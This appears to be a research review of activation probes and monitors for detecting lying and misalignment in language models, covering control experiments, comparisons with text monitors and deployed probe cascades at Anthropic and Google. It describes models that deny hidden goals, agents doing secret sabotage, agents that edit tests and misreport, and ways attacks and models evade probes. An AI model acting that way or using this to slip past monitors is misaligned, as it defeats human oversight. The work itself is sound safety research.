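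A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get any other answer from it. If a researcher labeled this answer a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere, the probe might be trained on sincere answers mislabeled as lies.

Independent checks confirm that labels are unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled answers with simple rules, such as whether the model changed its answer under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed after GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, and the team found even the revised labels hard to trust. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly in *Position* that many studies of humanlike misalignment rest on vague concepts and weak experiments, and need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to decide on deployment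 or regulation.

### The researchers' replies

An alternative is to look for statements that the model believes are false, without considering intent. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes. Researchers establish the belief by asking the model repeatedly without any pressure to lie, according to EleutherAI's account of a contest that used the same definition. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Smith and colleagues consider detecting this kind of lie useful and easier to study, but the approach still assumes that a belief expressed under a neutral prompt stays the same under a different one.

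Cooney and colleagues tried to verify beliefs more directly, by using models that write out their reasoning. In one case, a model asked for a French translation reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When the user later asked about her gender, the model's reasoning mentioned it and the need to deny knowing it, and its answer denied knowing it. This is much stronger evidence of a lie than a changed answer, because the model used the information in one task and hid it in another. The researchers also examined seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Both good and bad results on those models are therefore hard to interpret.

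Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this check only works for lies that researchers can already detect in at least one setting, because proving that a model is lying requires some way to detect the lie. Researchers could not use the check to confirm deception that a model never writes about. Smith and colleagues expect such deception to become more likely as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

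They also suggest studying agents, because actions can reveal what a model knows. A coding agent that secretly edits a test and then reports passing it leaves better evidence than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But natural cases have more possible explanations. For example, an agent may give a false report because it learned in training that reports of that kind earn a reward, not because it plans to mislead anyone.

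Probes trained on simple lies might still detect serious deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and that a company is unlikely to take a costly step such as withdrawing a model because of an untested detector's results. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince most people.

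If a probe detects general misbehavior instead of lying, how much that matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope," that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope," that they can help find cases worth investigating. They consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak one plausible. A probe that detects general misbehavior can still help find such cases, because investigators can then look for evidence in what the model did. Models trained against an activation monitor can learn to evade it, although *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training with a sufficiently sensitive lie detector can instead make them more honest.

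## Control experiments on what internal signals add to the visible text

Some of the probes in those experiments had learned to recognize an instruction or a trigger instead of a lie. More generally, a probe may score high because the text already reveals the answer, so any competent reader could do as well. It may also score high because it is measuring the model's output confidence, which a monitor can get without looking at activations.

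If a probe is no more accurate than a text monitor but needs a thousandth of the compute, it is still useful to an operator who wants to save compute. But to catch lies that look honest in the text, the probe must detect information that a reader of the text lacks.

In a strict sense, activations never contain such information. The model computes them from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the full input, the weights and unlimited computing power could work them out. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as

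*I(Y; A | O) = 0*

Here *Y* is the behavior to predict, *A* is the activations and *O* is everything the model has read. The expression is the information that *A* adds about *Y* once *O* is known. A real monitor has limited computing power and usually doesn't know how a particular model reacts to a particular text, so activations may still help it.

### Original runs and altered copies

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit by comparing monitors that read a model's original run with monitors that read an altered copy of that run. In the main task, a model read an online anecdote and judged whether its writer was in the wrong. The prompt included a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The model answered with one letter and no written reasoning.

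The team also ran each question without the hint, and kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. The monitor had to identify which of these answers the hint had changed. This tests for sycophancy, and the transcript doesn't directly show whether the hint changed the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. In a second task, an agent decided whether to accept a change to a program, and the data it retrieved included a planted note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change.

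Each monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that switches on after the model has answered. The adapter is trained to output yes or no to a question, such as whether the model's answer would have changed without the hint. It uses the internal state saved from the exchange, so the model doesn't have to process the text again. It still needs more computation than a linear probe, because the question has to pass through every layer of the model.

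The team made three kinds of copy by paraphrasing the prompt, putting the whole exchange into a single user message, or replaying the exchange word for word after a notice that it was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each kind of copy, but every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run.

Two simpler methods needed no training. One asked the model directly whether its answer would have changed. The other was the logit margin, which compares the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

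*margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)*

The margin is about −0.2 if the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55%, and about −4.6 if it gave 99%. A margin near zero means the hinted answer's probability was only slightly above 50%, so the hint is more likely to have changed the model's answer.

The table gives the AUROC for each method. The agent task covers only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything.

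| Method | Anecdotes, Qwen3 14B | Anecdotes, Qwen3 32B | Anecdotes, Gemma 4 12B | Anecdotes, Gemma 4 31B | Agent, Qwen3 14B | Agent, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Single-message copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
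| Replayed copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The monitors that read the original run did slightly better than those that read any of the copies. Their advantage over the strongest copy was between 0.004 and 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B on the anecdotes, the margin of error includes zero.

Most of what these monitors use is therefore not unique to the original run, since the model produces it again when it rereads the same words in a different setting. This doesn't show that an outside reader would do as well, because the same model processed every copy. A model's weights determine how readily it follows a hint, and its activations may reflect that whenever it reads the text. The exact wording mattered more than the format, since paraphrasing caused a larger drop in performance, of 0.07 to 0.10 on the anecdotes.

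The original run helped more in the 13% to 17% of test-set anecdotes where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases, but the monitors that read the original run had the highest average score for all four models, often by a wider margin than before. This gain has little effect on the overall scores because these cases are a minority. In an experiment on Qwen3 14B, access to the original run also helped a monitor predict, before the model had seen a hint, whether the hint would change its answer.

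### A very cheap signal

The logit margin, which takes a single subtraction to compute, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the anecdotes. The trained adapters that read the original run scored only 0.013 to 0.046 higher.

Its performance was much less consistent elsewhere. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower when paraphrasing changed the model's behavior than otherwise. On the agent task, it performed close to chance for Qwen3 14B. For Gemma 4 12B, it scored slightly higher than the adapter, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the adapter had less than half as much training data as in the other tests.

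The margin also requires a choice between two known answers, and the monitor has to know which one the hint favored. An agent that works for an hour and then writes a report provides no such pair. Oldfield and colleagues caution that the margin's success may not extend to complex behavior in long tasks.

### Removing output confidence from a probe's score

If two probabilities can do this well, a probe may score high simply by recovering them. Partial correlation can test for this by measuring how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts about each.

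Suppose a probe's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with a model's errors. The scores and the errors also each have a correlation of 0.6 with low confidence. The partial correlation is

*(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22*

More than half of the original correlation has disappeared. If the correlations with low confidence were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the remaining correlation would be about 0.02, and the probe would give the operator almost no information beyond the model's confidence.

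Carmichael applied this test to probes that predict a model's error on each token of Wikipedia text. The error is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It doesn't measure misaligned behavior, because a model can predict text well and still deceive its users. The analysis used ranks instead of raw values and removed the effects of the top token's probability and the activation vector's length.

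In the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 43.8% to 75.8% of the signal, with an average of 60.3%. When the controls also included a measure of how evenly GPT-2 spread its probabilities, its correlation fell to 0.211.

Some of the remaining signal seems to be available only inside the model. Carmichael trained a small network on GPT-2's last layer to predict errors, then controlled for those predictions too. A probe on a middle layer still had a partial correlation of 0.140.

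The practical gain over confidence was small, however. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, the probe alone caught 14.9% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%. At a flag rate of 10%, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%. On fluent false statements from TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three larger models.

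Carmichael also tried four activation statistics that require no trained probe and so would be the simplest activation monitors. On GPT-2, their partial correlations with error were −0.002 for the length of the activation vector, −0.010 for the sum of its squared values, −0.057 for the share of values that were active, and −0.110 for how evenly the activity was spread. A trained linear probe reached 0.282 on the same layer.

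The results for the first two statistics are unsurprising, because both measure the vector's length and the analysis had already removed the effect of length. The results for the other two are better evidence that simple summaries of activity miss what a trained probe detects, but they cover only one small, old model and one kind of error.

### Signals that training removes

Not every model keeps a readable error signal. Carmichael compared models from Pythia, a family whose members differ in size and shape but were trained on nearly the same data. Six of them had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. Three others, all with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens), ended up at about 0.10. Neither more complex probes nor reading other layers recovered the signal.

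Checkpoints saved during training show that the signal was present early and weakened later. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the partial correlation fell from 0.315 to 0.246 by the end of training. In the model with 1.4 billion, it fell from 0.297 to 0.106, although that model had become better at predicting text. Better performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be easier to monitor.

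Differences in model shape can't fully explain the results, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads but had partial correlations of 0.313 and 0.093. A model that loses this signal may still have others. In Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI's best anomaly detectors separated its two kinds of arithmetic prompts almost perfectly. A developer would have to check each new model for the particular signal a monitor needs.

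### Correct answers and answers the model believes

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct raise a similar problem, because a question's text already reveals how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried to predict whether one model would answer correctly from the activations of another model given the same question. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this generally worked about as well as using the first model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so whether one model had difficulty with a question was a good predictor of whether another would.

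The team then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. They still had no advantage on math. A model's own activations may reveal whether it remembers a particular fact, which an outside reader can't tell from the question.

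*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from the model's own opinion of its answer. After each answer, Lu asked the model whether the answer was right. In one example, a model answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14, then confidently says that this is right. A probe for correctness should give that answer a lower score than a correct answer that the model rejects.

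Lu built the probes from correct and incorrect answers in one subject, either math or film trivia, and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, covering four models, the probes tended to follow the model's judgment rather than the truth. The test used only cases in which the model was confident in its judgment, so it doesn't show how often the model's judgment conflicts with the truth.

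This is a serious flaw in a monitor for factual errors, but it could help a lie detector. A probe that follows the model's judgment could in principle detect an answer that contradicts the model's belief, though Lu did not test it on lies.

### Activation monitors and text monitors

Direct comparisons between internal signals and text monitors have had mixed results. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful requests to models that reason before answering, then predicted from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. Activations predicted this better than text monitors did. The text of the reasoning could mislead a reader because a model sometimes called a request illegal and then fulfilled it.

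For one model with 7 billion parameters, a linear probe had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.74 on three sets of harmful requests, while the best text classifier scored 0.52 to 0.65. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students on a test with 60 examples. Its lead was less clear on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. On that measure, a text classifier scored 0.61 and the probe 0.54 for a reasoning version of Llama 8B. The experiments also tested for compliance with harmful requests, which is misuse.

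*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies a case closer to misaligned behavior, in which models take an answer from a hint and then write reasoning to justify it without mentioning the hint. Probes that read activations before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes that read activations at the end of the reasoning did better. A stronger text monitor might have narrowed the gap.

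Other studies found that activations added nothing. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b."

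They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behavior. Descriptions from three tools that put activations into words did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. An earlier study, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), found that a model reading only the text could match or beat such tools at identifying features of the input.

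These tools are not lightweight monitors, and predicting the effect of a change is different from flagging a bad answer. But simple probes can also depend on what is visible in the text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests relied on alarming words and the phrasing of instructions, and did poorly at telling malicious from harmless text once the researchers controlled for these patterns.

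Gao compared a text monitor, which used word patterns, with an activation monitor at fixed false positive limits. For recognizing high-stakes requests, with a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%, the text monitor caught 37.8% of cases, the activation monitor caught 50.0%, and a combination of the two caught 64.2%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the text monitor caught 61.3% of cases, while the activation monitor and the combination each caught 71.9%. Recording the activations of one layer added no measurable delay to a single request on the system that Gao timed.

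The advantage disappeared when Gao tried to predict whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in its data. The agent did so in 38 cases. The text and activation monitors each caught two of them, and the combination caught one. Another activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on this task but caught none of the 38 at the same limit. A second agent test had too few harmless cases to set a reliable threshold.

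Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result in favor of activations in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from a collection in which half the transcripts contain a statement that the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, also ordered to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the monitor inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, along with a ready-made answer, and ran the probe on the activations.

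On the two benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. It was largest on one agent, where a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than did Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor.

However, the text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), while the activations depended on everything in the agent's context, including the order to carry out the side task. This extra information may explain part of the probes' lead. Detecting the order would not have been enough on its own, because the test counted steps before the sabotage began as harmless. The team also set each monitor's threshold on the test data, so catch rates on new data could be lower.

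A further test used models trained to deny having a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of them, and earlier detectors did poorly on those seven. Two of the models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. No monitor could have told them apart from the text alone without already knowing the models' goals.

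Across eight such models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at math. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, which compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying that its answer was untruthful. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this signal and 0.908 for the probe, so even here the models' output probabilities contained about as much usable information as their activations.

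## What deployed systems have shown

Several companies already use low-level runtime signals in products. Antivirus programs use Intel's processor counters to detect malware, and Anthropic and Google have added activation probes to the safeguards around their language models. These systems are designed to detect malware and misuse, not misaligned behavior, but they provide the best evidence of how much computing overhead such monitors add and how often they raise flags in everyday use.

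### Processor counters in antivirus software

Intel's Threat Detection Technology (TDT) reads the processor's performance counters while programs run, and a machine-learning model checks the readings for patterns typical of certain malware. TDT can run that model on the graphics unit built into the same chip, which leaves the main processor free for other work. It passes its detections to security software, which combines them with other evidence and decides whether to block a program.

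An early target was cryptojacking, in which an attacker secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In April 2021, Intel announced that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for businesses, had started using the counters to detect it. Microsoft now turns this feature on by default whenever its Defender antivirus program is running. Intel says in a white paper that TDT helps protect hundreds of millions of Windows PCs.

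Mining is well suited to this kind of detection because it repeats the same mathematical operations for as long as it can. An attacker can hide or rewrite the code but still has to do the computation. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes malware that ran its mining code inside Notepad, which drove the processor's load to its maximum and kept it there. Defender blocked the program after combining TDT's readings with signs that something had inserted foreign code into Notepad. Zhou and colleagues had hidden ransomware in a similar text editor, and their classifiers missed it because the encryption changed the counts only slightly.

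It is unclear how much the counters contribute to Defender's results. In July 2022, Defender found cryptojackers that misuse legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day, but that figure covers all its detection methods.

SE Labs' *Enterprise Advanced Security (Ransomware)* (2023), a test that Intel commissioned, is the closest thing to an independent measurement of TDT. The testers attacked Intel and AMD laptops with ransomware from nine families, including copies they disguised with tools that criminals commonly use. The AMD laptops had no comparable hardware detector, so they relied on security software alone.

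| Setup | Original ransomware caught | Disguised ransomware caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel: TDT and security software | 49 of 50 | 82 of 85 | 97% |
| Intel: TDT, security software inactive | 44 of 50 | 77 of 85 | 90% |
| Intel: TDT, no security software | 28 of 30 | 48 of 52 | 93% |
| AMD: security software only | 30 of 50 | 68 of 85 | 73% |

TDT caught disguised ransomware about as often as it caught the original versions, which supports Intel's claim that traditional disguises do not work against it. But those disguises change how a file looks to ordinary security software, so the test provides little evidence about malware that adapts to the hardware detector itself, the kind that defeated the classifiers in Khasawneh's experiments.

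TDT did worst on NetWalker, a malware family that runs in memory without needing a file on disk. With the security software inactive, TDT caught 5 of 11 NetWalker attacks, compared with 116 of 124 attacks from the other families. Eleven attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is surprising because fileless malware still has to run on the processor.

Intel credits TDT with improving detection by 24 percentage points, the difference between 97% on Intel laptops and 73% on AMD laptops, but the laptops differed in more than whether they had TDT. Running the security software on the same Intel laptops with TDT switched off would have been a better comparison. Some of the gain is probably real, since TDT caught about 90% of the attacks on its own.

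SE Labs found no false positives, but it tested only 25 harmless programs and websites. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 25. Microsoft turned on cryptojacking detection by default, which is indirect evidence that false alarms are rare enough for customers to tolerate.

TDT's mining and ransomware detectors look for known kinds of malware. In the white paper, Intel acknowledges that companies make little use of anomaly detectors because many of them raise more false alarms. Intel also describes a new anomaly detector, meant to raise fewer false alarms, that watches legitimate programs for signs that an attacker has taken them over. It can keep learning after installation, and security software can undo an update that seems wrong. In tests with Microsoft, the detector caught every attack sample.

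This detector can use counters and a much more detailed source, a complete record of the branches a program takes. Intel rates detection from the complete record as "excellent" and detection from counters as "limited," but the record takes far more computation to process. As with GPU telemetry, the data that needs the least processing is also the least informative. Intel moved part of the record's processing to the built-in graphics unit to make the detector practical.

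### From cost estimates to live traffic

For language models, the first obstacle was the compute needed to run a second model as a filter. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several lower-compute ways to detect requests for information about biological weapons. They could not publish the actual compute figures for Anthropic's models, so the percentages here are illustrative. Of the smaller models they tried as separate classifiers, the most compute-intensive used about 25% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of only the main model's last layer detected the requests about as well with about 4%, and a linear probe needed about 0.1%.

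The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. They were more useful as the first stage of a cascade, which used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, without a significant loss in detection. However, the people who wrote the attacks in the test data were trying to get past other classifiers, and the team warned that probes might do worse against people attacking them directly.

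McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on realistic data that included medical records, discussions of mental health and requests to use software tools. On average, the probes ranked cases about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation.

Training on examples from the intended use improved the probes substantially. Adding just 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed a 70-billion-parameter language model that had received only instructions. This is encouraging for companies that can label some of their own traffic. But the probes were built to detect situations where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice, not the bad answers themselves.

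Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then built a system for live traffic. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines their scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The team kept the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than another language model's scores did. Combining the classifier with the probe caught more attacks than combining it with the other language model, even though the probe needs almost no extra computation.

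In December 2025, the team ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real requests without blocking any answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is a single attack strategy that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

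| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Live traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe followed by a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

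The team reports a 40-fold cost reduction relative to the single classifier in the second row, or about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. Some of the savings came from newer models and more efficient software, so the eightfold drop from the cascade of two language models to the system with a probe is a better estimate of the probe's contribution.

The flag rate of 0.05% is slightly higher than the rates for the two systems in the middle rows. Since some flags may be correct, it is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system wrongly flagged. That is low enough to make automatic blocking plausible, unlike the rates for most monitors in laboratory studies. But the flag rate does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

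Anthropic had people try to break the system for an estimated 1,736 hours to find attacks it missed. They found one serious vulnerability, but no strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is much stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, because the participants could respond to the system's decisions. Still, one discovery is too few to show that the system is safer than the earlier cascade. If the two were equally vulnerable, the same number of attempts would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. Experts outside the program had also broken the earlier cascade with a strategy that worked on all the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

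### Why averages fail on long inputs

Google has also put probes into Gemini, its main language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that now use cascades starting with a probe. Kramár and colleagues explain how they got probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main problem was input length. Users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, such as several large collections of code, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines.

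The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage affects the result less as the amount of harmless text grows.

Suppose a probe gives each ordinary token a score of −1 and each token in a harmful request a score of 4, and flags inputs that average above 0. A 50-token harmful request surrounded by 150 ordinary tokens averages (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 = 0.25, so the probe flags it. If the same request is in a 900,000-token input, the average is about −0.9997, while a harmless input scores −1. Lowering the threshold would not help, because harmless inputs normally differ from one another by far more than 0.0003.

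Using the highest token score solves this problem, because extra harmless text cannot lower the maximum. But each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a 1,000-token input has about a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token input has about a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe takes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, with equal weights, one stray token that scores 4 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.5, so the probe does not flag it. Ten consecutive tokens from the harmful request still average 4, no matter how long the rest of the input is.

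Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had used a similar solution, a moving average that gives half the weight to the current token and half to the average so far:

*mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁*

Here *sₜ* is the current token's score, between 0 and 1. The final score is the highest value of the moving average *m*. After a series of zeros, one token with a score of 1 raises *m* to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875.

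The table shows how some of the designs did in Google's tests. The first three columns give the share of attacks that each monitor missed, and the last gives the share of long harmless inputs that it flagged.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long inputs missed | Reworded attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
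| Attention probe, learned weights for each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The simple average did reasonably well on short attacks but missed 99% of those in long inputs. Learning to weight some tokens more heavily helped only a little, probably because even small weights add up over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and flagged few long harmless inputs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at ones that use maximum scores.

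Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, cutting the share of attacks it missed to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The selected probe got most of this benefit after training only on short inputs, which could matter for companies that retrain probes often.

Averaging sometimes works well. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, a simple average was among the best methods, because the seriousness of a situation is often apparent throughout a conversation. The right method depends on how widely the evidence is spread. If an AI agent did one deceptive thing during hours of honest work, the record of that work would resemble Google's long inputs, and a monitor that averaged over the whole task could easily miss the deception.

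Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster version of Gemini, had a slightly lower overall error rate than the selected probe when it read every input. A cascade, in which the probe passed some inputs on to Flash, did slightly better than either alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Nearly all of that cost must have come from Flash, since the probe costs almost nothing.

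### Attacks designed to get through

Probes that handled long inputs were still vulnerable to determined attackers. When a language model reworded the attacks, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. Another probe missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless inputs, so an operator could not use it to block answers.

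The reworded attacks were not an especially hard test. The team first tried improving each attack over several attempts, but this was not much better than rewording it once, so the final test used the simpler method. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense. According to recent work they mention, doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

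Google and Anthropic measured different things, so Anthropic's seemingly much better results are not directly comparable with Google's. Google counted every harmful prompt that got through, while Anthropic counted a vulnerability only if a single strategy worked on most of the eight questions and produced detailed answers. A system can stop nearly all such strategies and still let through many individual prompts. The subjects also differed, and requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to block without also blocking legitimate users because they can closely resemble ordinary security work.

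### Monitoring deployed models for misalignment

All these production results concern misuse. The probes that Kramár and colleagues studied read only the user's input, so they finish before the model starts to answer. Anthropic's system also checks the answer, but its developers trained it to detect information about weapons. A model that deliberately gave bad advice on an ordinary question would probably not trigger either system.

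Developers look at activations for signs of misalignment before they release a model. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, it used a tool that describes activations in words, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In April 2026, the company also published analyses of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity during misaligned behavior. These audits suggest that activations can reveal important information that is missing from the text. But auditors can use slow tools and examine a few cases closely, while a monitor has to score every request. The audits also do not show whether a company keeps reading activations for signs of misalignment after release.

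Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to misalignment. A model that is good at both could plan something harmful without leaving much evidence in its written reasoning, which would make text monitoring harder.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a longer risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, outlines its three main threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A low risk rating in such a report would not by itself show that monitoring works, since a model may pose little risk only because its abilities are limited.

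Anthropic has published flag rates for its misuse safeguards and the results of attempts to break them. Comparable figures for misalignment would need to include how often a monitor detects misaligned behavior that researchers deliberately produced, because natural cases are rare and hard to confirm.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts and covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong. In December, the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

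AISI concluded in December that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning as a source of evidence. Activations are one alternative, since a model has to compute them whether or not it writes down its reasoning. But experiments with lie detectors support AISI's conclusion, because probes that worked well on lies models were instructed to tell did much worse on lies they had been trained to tell.
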